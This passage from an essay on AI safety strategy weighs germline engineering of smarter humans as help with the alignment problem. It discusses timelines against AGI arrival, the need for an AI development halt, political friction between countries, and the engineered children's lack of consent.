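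The better argument may be that cleverer people could help in ways other than alignment research. *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, from If Anyone Builds It, suggests that they would be better at designing treaties, professional rules and social norms. Benson-Tilsen adds that if millions of brilliant people were already curing diseases, there would be less reason to gamble on AGI. Both effects could make a halt last longer, which would help even if alignment research advanced no faster than capabilities.

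Timing is a more serious problem. Benson-Tilsen guesses that $200 million to $1 billion could make strong germline engineering technically possible within five or ten years. The children would then need about 20 years to grow up, so they could hardly contribute before the early 2050s. Another commenter expects the whole process to take around 50 years, because doctors would want to see one slightly modified generation reach adulthood before making larger changes. Both timelines are far too slow if AGI arrives in the next ten years. Benson-Tilsen thinks AGI is more likely than not to be over 20 years away, though he assumes no one agrees with him.

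Biological enhancement therefore needs a halt or slow progress in AI about as much as emulation does. Unlike emulation research, it wouldn't keep supplying AI developers with new algorithms during a halt, but it could still weaken the halt politically. Benson-Tilsen admits that germline engineering is the most politically contentious of the methods and that countries quarrelling over it might stop cooperating on AI. The children also can't consent to being engineered, and they would be free not to work on alignment.
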